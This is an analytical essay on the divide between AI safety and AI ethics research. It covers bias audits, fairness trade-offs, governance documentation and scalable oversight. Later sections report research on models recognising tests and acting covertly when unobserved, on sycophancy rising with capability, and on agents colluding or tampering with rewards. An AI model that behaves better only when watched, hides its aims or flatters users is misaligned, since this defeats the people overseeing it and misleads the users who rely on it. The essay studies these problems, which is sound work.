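|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
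| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding common American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

This is uncomfortable for the safety community. MT-Bench is a standard measure of alignment, and researchers use QuALITY to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly. A model's scores on both depend mostly on how capable it is, which is not true of most of the bias tests from AI ethics. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its alignment score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The sycophancy result is more worrying in another way, because the more capable models flattered their users more.

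A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still be useful. If more capable models really are better at understanding what people want, that improvement is real, but it would have come without any special effort on safety, so it can't show that such effort works. A low correlation doesn't prove that a bias test is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Some bias tests also track capability. The version of BBQ whose questions contain enough information to settle the answer has a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ's creators included this version only for comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

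Refusal rates have a different flaw, which is that they can depend on how the prompts are framed. When *RefusalBench* gave five models its full set of 36 biology prompts, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%. Under another framing of the prompts, Sonnet still refused 80.6% but Nova Pro refused 86.7%. Ranking the same two models by refusal rate would therefore give opposite answers about which is more cautious.

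### Whose safety

Ethics scholars also object to how safety advocates use the word "safety". Bristow and colleagues write that keeping it for extinction implies that discrimination by a police AI system isn't a matter of safety for the people it affects. The false face match that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest made her less safe in any ordinary sense. Content moderation would not have helped her, because a face-matching program returns a list of faces, with nothing offensive to remove. Alignment in Christiano's sense might not have helped either. A program can do what its designers and the police want and still fail Black women more often than white men because nobody made accuracy for Black women a priority.

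Bristow and colleagues add that "misalignment" can be a euphemism when someone loses a job or gets a criminal record because of a biased system. The word suggests a technical slip between a designer and a machine, and leaves out the person harmed and the official who relied on the result.

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, similarly counts racist policing among the harms already happening. A speaker on the podcast The Good Robot doesn't want to belittle existential risk, but wants to "join the dots" between it and discriminatory police tools. Face matching is one link between them. Officers arrested Woodruff because they trusted a machine's output too much, and people supervising a far more capable AI could make the same mistake.

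Safety advocates can reply that if "safety" covers everything from slurs to extinction, the word is little help in deciding what to work on. That is a reasonable argument for more precise terms, such as "loss of control" or "wrongful arrest", but it doesn't entitle either side to the general word. The choice of word can also decide who gets help. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The institute would still work on criminal uses of AI, so its remit covered people whose bank accounts criminals emptied with AI, but not people whom police arrested on a false match.

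## The charge that ethics research avoids technical work

Ethics scholars often ask AI companies for justice, inclusion or accountability, and an engineer can reasonably ask in return which part of the model to change. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller call this complaint the Scoping Argument. Because ethics scholars criticise whole social systems, the complaint goes, engineers find their recommendations hard to express formally and build into software. The argument has three steps:

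1. Engineers can act on a demand only if somebody turns it into something they can build or measure.
2. It is very hard to do that with the main demands of AI ethics, such as justice and inclusion.
3. So research in AI ethics gives engineers little to work with.

A safety advocate could add that controlling very capable AI is largely an engineering problem, so a field that can't help engineers can do little to help with control. But Roytburg and Miller quote no safety researcher who says this. They cite an article by Munn called "The uselessness of AI ethics" and a review by Sadek and colleagues of the obstacles to responsible AI, both from journals about AI's ethics and social effects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention people who dismiss ethics research as "non-technical", without naming any. Neither paper shows that safety researchers defend the complaint in print, though it may be common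 in conversation.

The charge that ethics scholars do no technical work is false. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely about ethics at 12 conferences. Even if these included every paper from the three specialised conferences, more than 1,350 appeared at general machine learning and language processing conferences, which mostly publish technical work. The more serious version of the charge is that engineers can't use what ethics scholars produce.

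### Two fair tests that conflict

The best-known technical result about fairness explains a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased because Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of defendants rated high-risk in each group did reoffend.

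Both sides had their figures right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how that was possible. She related four quantities, which anyone can work out separately for each group:

- The base rate (p) is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low-risk.
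- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the program rates high-risk.

Her formula is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula for the false positive rate follows from counting. The people who reoffend and get a high-risk rating make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false alarms for each correct one, gives the false alarms as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the people who don't reoffend.

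Suppose a program has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffend and only 30% of group B do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | About 13% |

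High-risk ratings are right 70% of the time in both groups, which meets Northpointe's standard of fairness. But people in group A who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as such people in group B, which is the disparity ProPublica objected to.

An engineer can choose which measure differs between the groups, but she can't make all of them equal. If she gives group B the same error rates as group A, a high-risk rating will be right only half the time in group B. If she keeps a PPV of 0.7 for both groups and lowers group A's false-positive rate to match group B's, the program will miss 70% of group A's reoffenders, against 30% of group B's. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program produces no false positives.

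In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the formula, this difference would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if the program had the same PPV and missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups. Some critics said ProPublica's cutoff for "high-risk", 4 on a ten-point scale, was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at 7 too.

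She also calculated the effect of the imbalance under a simple sentencing rule. If a court gave one year to everyone rated low-risk and three years to everyone rated high-risk, people in group A who would never reoffend would serve about four months longer on average than their counterparts in group B.

This research contradicts the second step of the Scoping Argument, at least for fairness. "Treat both groups fairly" can be defined precisely in several ways, and Chouldechova proved that a program usually can't satisfy all of them. An engineer who knows this can stop looking for a program that does.

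Chouldechova can't decide which test to keep from the formula alone, and she calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends on how each mistake affects people. If a hiring program lets through an unsuitable candidate, the employer spends a little extra time on an interview, but if a program used in a criminal court wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous, he may stay in jail.

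### An audit and what the vendors changed

*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), identified a fault in face-classifying software that engineers could measure and repair. Buolamwini and Gebru began with the photo collections that researchers used to test such software. In two of these, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well overall while doing badly on people with darker skin.

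They therefore built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these parliaments because many of their members were women and because their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist sorted the faces by a six-point scale that doctors use for skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru then had three commercial products label each face male or female. These were the error rates:

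| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company that published only the bottom row would have hidden the problem. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for at least 61% of each product's mistakes.

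The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by separately analyzing South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and many of the members had lighter skin. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

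In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It claimed to have cut error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, provided a more independent check, though Buolamwini was reviewing the effects of her own audit. They found that all three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months, and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

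This comparison suggests that publicity made the difference, but the five companies may have differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru had also offered their photographs for download, so some of the improvement may have come from companies practicing on that kind of portrait. Even so, the audit led engineers to change training data and software, the kind of result that ethics research seldom produces, according to the Scoping Argument.

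Ece Kamar, a researcher at Microsoft, called fixing bias caused by incomplete data mainly a technical challenge. She thought it was harder to know what to do when a system's bias reflects society's. For example, an image search for "CEO" returned mostly men at a time when women ran less than 5% of the 500 largest American companies. Adding more photographs wouldn't help the engineers decide whether the search should reflect that fact.

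### Reasons not to formalise

Some ethics scholars dispute the first step of the Scoping Argument, which assumes that a useful demand is one that somebody can build into software. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "abstraction traps" for researchers who try to make machine learning fair. Abstraction here means describing a program only by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the people and institutions around it.

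- **Framing trap:** researchers test the program alone, although fairness depends on everyone involved in the decision.
- **Portability trap:** they reuse a tool in a setting that works differently.
- **Formalism trap:** they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness.
- **Ripple effect trap:** they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- **Solutionism trap:** they never ask whether the best solution might involve no new technology.

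Their example of the framing trap is a program that advises a judge on whether to release a defendant before trial. Suppose there are 100 white and 100 Black defendants who would all return to court if released, and the program wrongly recommends holding 30 from each group. The program is fair by the standard of equal false-positive rates. But if the judge overrules it for 10 of the 30 white defendants and only 2 of the 30 Black ones, the court jails 20 white defendants and 28 Black ones who would have returned. An engineer who examines only the program will miss this disparity.

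Selbst and colleagues suggest that engineers include at least one social element, such as the judge, in the system whose fairness they assess. A court could act on this by recording what its judges do with the scores and measuring the outcomes. Selbst and colleagues also say that avoiding the formalism trap doesn't require rejecting mathematics.

Some AI ethics researchers have criticized their own field for relying too heavily on formal methods, which is nearly the opposite of avoiding technical work. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" (2019) argues that researchers have written many papers proposing mathematical definitions of fairness, and that almost all of them leave out the social setting.

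Ethics scholars also argue that a formula can miss what matters. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for a legitimate reason doesn't, and a test that looks only at outcomes can't tell the two cases apart. Citizens debate what counts as fair, and legislators change it, so a programmer who fixes one definition in code takes a side in that debate without a vote.

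"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" advises against building a model when people disagree about what fairness requires or keep changing their minds, or when the setting is too complex or too poorly understood to model. Showing that a project meets either condition is useful technical work, just as it is when a structural engineer finds that the ground won't support a bridge.

But refusing to build has drawbacks too. A court without the program must still decide whom to hold, and Selbst and colleagues accept that probation officers and judges can be biased. So a recommendation not to build is well supported only if someone has compared the court's likely decisions with and without the program.

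Other scholars go further. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares how software engineers and scholars in the human sciences understand fairness, describes calls from the humanities for "ethical refusal", or asking whether some technologies should exist at all. It also reports calls to confront the hierarchies that technology often reproduces. The Scoping Argument seems strongest against this kind of advice, since no engineer can train a model to confront a hierarchy. But a university, for example, can follow the advice by not buying software that ranks applicants.

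Safety advocates also make nontechnical recommendations. Neither the pause letter nor the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence included instructions for changing a model. Many safety researchers work on alignment because designers can't write down exactly what they want a machine to do, and Selbst and colleagues make a similar point about fairness. Advocates who urge caution about superintelligence because we can't yet specify human values well enough should take the same reason seriously when the system is a risk score.

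Some researchers have also tried to turn this kind of criticism into instructions for engineers. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) propose a method for finding where people, software and AI together could treat somebody unfairly, and for deriving requirements that reduce the danger. They tried it in several organisations where bias is a particular concern. Their work is a counterexample to the charge, but it also supports part of it, because they say that such systematic methods remain limited.

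### What participation can produce

Participatory methods, in which researchers involve the people a system will affect in designing it, are one answer to the complaint that engineers cannot act on a call for inclusion. These methods can produce a list of requirements, a ranking of values, an objection that stops a project, or sometimes a number.

The cut-off for a high-risk rating in a criminal court is such a number. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone who would not reoffend. If the score is an accurate probability and correct decisions cost nothing, the court minimizes the total cost by flagging everyone whose probability of reoffending is above 1/(1 + k), where k is this ratio. The cut-off is about 28% if k is 2.6 and about 6% if k is 15.

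A panel that included former defendants and victims of crime might choose a very different ratio. If its members decided that wrongly jailing someone is twice as bad as missing a future offender, k would be 0.5 and the cut-off would rise to about 67%. The engineer would then have an equally exact instruction from people who live with the results.

The members of such a panel may not agree, and a company can consult them and then ignore them. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers may become "accidental kingmakers" by listening mainly to groups they already know. Participation also doesn't resolve the conflict that Chouldechova found, though it gives affected people a say in which kind of unfairness to accept.

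### Where the charge keeps its force

The charge is much stronger when it concerns the newest AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that research on three subjects is concentrated on the safety side:

- **Robustness** is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or somebody is trying to fool it.
- **Mechanistic interpretability** is the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. In circuit analysis, for example, researchers trace which parts of a network produce a particular result.
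- **Agent behaviour** includes problems such as AI agents colluding with one another or tampering with the signal that rewards them.

Ethics papers discuss agents, but they usually focus on how AI systems can make human interactions more inclusive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 59 papers as seriously combining the problems of ethics and safety, but even these don't cover robustness against attack.

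The study's method probably exaggerates the contrast between ethics and safety research, because all its ethics papers come from AIES and FAccT, and fairness research at machine-learning conferences wasn't counted as ethics. The researchers also report some overlap between the fields. Ethics researchers have used autoencoders, networks that learn compressed descriptions of data, to study bias inside models, and some have worked on stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards.

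The remaining gap matters because audits like Gender Shades don't transfer easily to agents. Buolamwini and Gebru knew the right answer for every portrait, and the face classifiers had no way to recognise an audit and behave differently. An agent that handles welfare claims may take hundreds of steps with no known right answers, and a capable one might detect an audit. To find out whether such an agent treats disabled claimants fairly, a scholar may have to look inside the model. Roytburg and Miller recommend that ethics researchers use the safety side's interpretability tools for deeper audits.

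### The same traps in safety research

Safety researchers can fall into the abstraction traps too. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) uses the traps to analyze several areas of AI research, including AI safety, and concludes that every area it examines risks the formalism trap. Alignment benchmarks that mostly track capability are a likely example of that trap.

The framing trap also has a close parallel in safety work. Suppose a company uses a second model to read an agent's written reasoning and raise an alert when the agent plans something harmful. In laboratory tests, the monitor catches 95 of 100 harmful plans. At the company, an employee who sees hundreds of alerts a day dismisses 40% of the genuine ones as false alarms, so only 57 of 100 harmful plans are stopped. The laboratory figure is accurate, but it is weak evidence about how well the company is protected, just as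 a test of the risk score alone is weak evidence about the court.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the safety papers almost never use participatory methods or address the transparency of institutions. Some safety researchers have called for a more sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with its users and institutions, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that few have connected it closely to ethics scholars' concerns.

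Users and institutions matter even for the most technical safety problems. Researchers on scalable oversight, for example, need some standard of what people want from the systems being supervised, and Roytburg and Miller suggest that participatory design could help supply it. Without participatory design or something similar, an oversight method could work perfectly and still only enforce the preferences of whoever was in charge. A court using such a method would get the cut-off its officials had chosen, whether or not they had consulted any defendants.

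## Whether ethics governance tools can scale to frontier and superhuman AI

Legislators and companies that want to act on ethics research usually reach for a form to fill in or an audit to pass. The best-known tools are datasheets for training data, model cards, algorithmic impact assessments and bias audits. Safety advocates object that these suit a program that sorts job applications but would fail for a system that can do almost anything, especially one more capable than its auditors. Whether they are right depends on what the tools take for granted:

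- People know what they will use the system for.
- Its results include something an auditor can measure.
- The auditor can tell a good result from a bad one.
- The system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

### Datasheets for training data

Electronic components, even cheap capacitors, come with a datasheet listing their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data used to train and test AI models. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what others should and should not use it for, how they will distribute it, and who will maintain it. A developer of face-matching software might then learn, before building anything, that a dataset contains mostly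 lighter-skinned faces.

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset builders to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. They advised against automating the answers because they wanted the writing to make people think. When they tested an early version with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the questions on law and ethics if these were grouped in one section. The final version spreads them among the other questions.

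Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, that nobody can foresee every use of a dataset, and that builders who scrape data from websites often have no way to ask the people in it for consent. Frontier developers scrape far more text than anyone could read. Meta said that it trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. To fill in the datasheet's section on contents, a developer therefore has to rely on samples and on software that searches for particular material.

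Documentation is still worth having at that scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that a few extra questions would make the form cover security too. Knowing what is in the data can also help with catastrophic risk. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data of several small models, and found that attackers had much more trouble retraining the models to supply it. But no one can reliably predict what a frontier model will be able to do from a description of its training data.

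### Model cards

A model card describes the finished model instead of its data. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a card of one or two pages with each model. Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji were among the co-authors. In the card, the developer states who built the model and when, what it should and should not be used for, what data went into training and testing, and what ethical problems and other limits remain. The central part is a set of test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups.

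They use a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why results are needed for combinations of groups, such as Black women. The judges reasoned that because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory jobs, it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A card that gave results only for "women" and "Black people" could hide the same gap.

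One of their sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. It lists fun uses, such as adding cartoon smiles, and warns against using the program to judge emotion. Its test results show that the program's "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups. The other sample card compares two versions of a program that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The early version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better.

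Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standard forms were unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon. They therefore recommended outside audits and deliberate attempts to make models fail. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, supports their caution. It found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and were much less likely to fill in those on limitations and evaluation. It also found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers some commercial reason to write good ones.

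### Algorithmic impact assessments

An organisation carries out an impact assessment before it starts using a system, to decide whether it should. The AI Now Institute published a well-known framework for public agencies in 2018. Under it, an agency would tell the public which automated systems it uses or plans to use, assess their likely effects on fairness and justice, let outside researchers examine them, invite comments, and give people a way to challenge the result.

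Canada's federal government adopted a more mechanical version. Officials answer a questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects and the data, and their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. The rules tighten with each level, and at levels three and four a person must make the final decision. Officials also earn points for precautions such as testing for bias, and if they earn at least 80% of the available points, the impact score falls by 15%. For example, a program for ranking visa applications with a raw score of 55% would be at level three. With enough precautions, its score would drop below 50%, moving it to level two, where the program may decide without a person. That may be a reasonable reward for care, but the officials who answer the questionnaire usually work for the department that wants the program.

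A government also has to know which systems it has before it can assess their impact. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, a practice that state auditors examined in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city answered that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies are therefore reporting more tools, but the total doesn't show how many they leave out.

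Of the four tools, the assessment depends least on testing. An official can ask who would suffer if a system failed, and who could reverse the decision, without knowing how the system works, but must know what decision the system will make. Canada's form suits visa applications, where the applicant, the decision and the right of appeal are clear. It is harder to see how anyone would complete it for a general chatbot that millions of people use for their own purposes.

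### Bias audits

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, and it began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

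The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor starts with records of how the tool has treated real applicants, or with test data if there aren't enough records. For a tool that picks people to move forward, the steps are:

1. Work out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selected. The groups are those of sex, of race or ethnicity, and of the two combined.
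2. Find the group with the highest rate.
3. Divide every group's rate by that one. The result is the group's impact ratio.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 450 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 0.67 |

A ratio of 0.67 is below 0.8, the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American regulators use to spot possible discrimination. The tool would have to select 60 more people from group B to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and may keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

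For tools that score applicants, the rule uses a different test, in which the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critical analysis of this measure, argues that it cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 18 of them come from group A, applicants from group B are one-ninth as likely to get an interview as applicants from group A.

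*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Even so, this is close to the easiest case for an audit, since an applicant either moves forward or does not, and anyone can count those outcomes.

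### How the New York law worked in practice

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since it covers a tool only if its output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule people. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers who comply but can't tell whether any others have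 broken the law.

Almost all the published impact ratios looked good, with only nine of 386 below 0.8. Employers may have published only the favorable audits. Some auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer had taken down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8. Publishing a bad ratio could lead to a lawsuit, while the fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

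A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had less favorable results. It covered all 116 audits the researchers could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. The figures from the two studies are compatible, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

They also found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Suppose the example above also included 200 people whose group nobody recorded, and all of them belonged to group B. If the tool rejected them all, group B's selection rate would be 25% (300 out of 1,200) and its ratio 0.56. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be about 42% and the ratio 0.93. So missing data on a tenth as many people as the audit counted could turn a failing ratio into a clear pass. Gerchick and colleagues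 calculated such ranges for real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed, more realistically, that the missing applicants resembled the others.

About one in six audit reports used test data. Some of that data consisted of randomly generated scores, which give no information about how a tool treats people.

The city did little to enforce the law. State auditors called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that city officials found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 among the same companies. The city has since promised improvements.

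None of these failures depends on how capable the software is. The legislators let employers decide whether the law covered them, created no central register of audits, and left enforcement to complaints from applicants, who seldom know that an employer has used a tool to assess them. Better drafting could fix all of these flaws, but not the problems that arise in auditing a frontier model.

### Where the assumptions fail

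Gebru and Torres object that nobody can write tests for every purpose an AGI might serve, and the same problem applies to bias audits of general chatbots. New York's bias-audit rule may not cover a chatbot that a recruiter asks to rank ten applicants, because she can treat its ranking as one factor among several, weighted no more than the rest. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) finds that laws in America and Europe often don't clearly define what it means to "audit" an AI.

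People also discover new abilities in models after their release. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested an OpenAI model on arithmetic word problems. On one set, it got 17.7% right, but the same model got 78.7% when they added the words "Let's think step by step" before its answer. A model card written at release could have reported the lower figure in good faith, and it would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to worry about the model's abilities. Users now also connect models to search engines, code interpreters and one another, which gives them abilities that no test of the model alone would reveal.

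Unlike hiring software, a frontier model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is a problem because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During one training run, the share of tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test and more often if they did not.

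To see how this affects a test result, suppose an agent breaks the rules in 10% of cases when it thinks its work is real and in 1% when it suspects a test.

| Tests in which the agent suspects a test | Rule-breaking that the auditor measures | True rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

If models recognise tests only as often as Apollo and OpenAI observed, an auditor would be only slightly too optimistic about their behaviour. The error becomes serious if models come to recognise most tests, and researchers who read only a model's written reasoning will miss any suspicion that it doesn't write down. In the same study, special training cut one model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. Because the model might have recognised the tests, the researchers could not tell how much of that drop was real improvement.

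The remaining assumption is that the auditor can judge the output. Buolamwini and Gebru could check face classifiers against labelled photos, but a person reviewing 100,000 lines of code that a model wrote overnight has no such reference. She can check that the program runs, but she may miss a weakness that someone could exploit later. If models come to do research that their auditors don't understand, the auditors won't be able to tell good work from skilful sabotage.

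### Supervising work that people cannot grade

The safety community calls methods meant to solve this last problem "scalable oversight". They all rely on the idea that checking work can be easier than doing it, particularly if the checker has help. For example, a reader who could not have written a proof may still follow it line by line, and a second AI model can point to the line most likely to be wrong.

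In one version of the idea, called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than the models decides which one won. The method works if it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. In other versions, a model criticises another model's work, or people split a large task into pieces small enough to check. Researchers also study whether a strong model can learn good behaviour from a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgments.

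The most encouraging results come from Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker AI models chose it 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one.

The judges in Khan's tests lacked access to a text, which is different from lacking the ability to understand it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped in tests like Khan's but had mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was only less capable. The second case is closer to supervising a superhuman system.

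*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, tested the weaker-supervisor approach by training GPT-4 on labels from a much less capable model. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than its supervisor, at roughly the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, but did not recover its full ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system strong enough to beat it in about ten of eleven ordinary contests. The success rate was about 52% in debate, but only about 10% when the overseer had to find a hidden weakness in code. These estimates come from games between existing models, so they are limited evidence about superhuman systems, but they do not support the view that the methods already work.

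Nearly all of these experiments use tasks with known answers, because the researchers otherwise couldn't tell whether oversight had succeeded. They show that people and weaker models can sometimes supervise stronger ones on such tasks, but nobody has shown that this works when the answers are unknown.

An ethics scholar can fairly point out that both fields have this problem. Safety advocates are right that a bias audit can't certify a superhuman machine, but they have no tool that can. Tests of whether a model could help build a weapon assume that the testers have drawn out its full ability, and Kojima's example shows that they may not have. METR's tasks are already too short to measure the newest models reliably. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that papers from both fields share concerns about inadequate governance mechanisms and poor transparency.

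### System cards, safety cases and outside audits

The documents that frontier developers now publish draw heavily on ethics tools. OpenAI wrote that its 2023 GPT-4 system card was inspired by model cards. A system card covers the model along with its filters and other safeguards, includes test results for both bias and dangerous abilities, and can run to more than a hundred pages. It shares the main weakness of model cards, because the company that wants to sell the model writes it.

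A safety case is more ambitious. The developer argues, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, and a regulator or outside expert looks for the weak step. The idea comes from nuclear power, aviation and railways, so ethics scholars can't claim it as their own, although it has a clear resemblance to an impact assessment. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four ways in which a developer might argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe:

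- It isn't capable enough to do so.
- Outside controls would stop it.
- It could do so but would behave well.
- Trustworthy AI advisers say that it is safe.

Each argument depends on an assumption that tests may fail to confirm. A model may have abilities that testers haven't found, which would undermine the first argument. An argument from good behaviour is only as strong as the evidence that the model doesn't behave better during tests than in use. But the format has an advantage over a scorecard, because the developer must state these assumptions, which critics can then challenge.

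Outside audits are the tool most directly connected with AI ethics. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no company's permission to test products already on sale. Stephen Casper, the safety researcher who urged his colleagues to take present harms seriously, argues with his co-authors that this approach is no longer enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), their paper for the ethics conference FAccT, argues that auditors of advanced models should also be able to examine a model's internal workings, training data, code and documentation.

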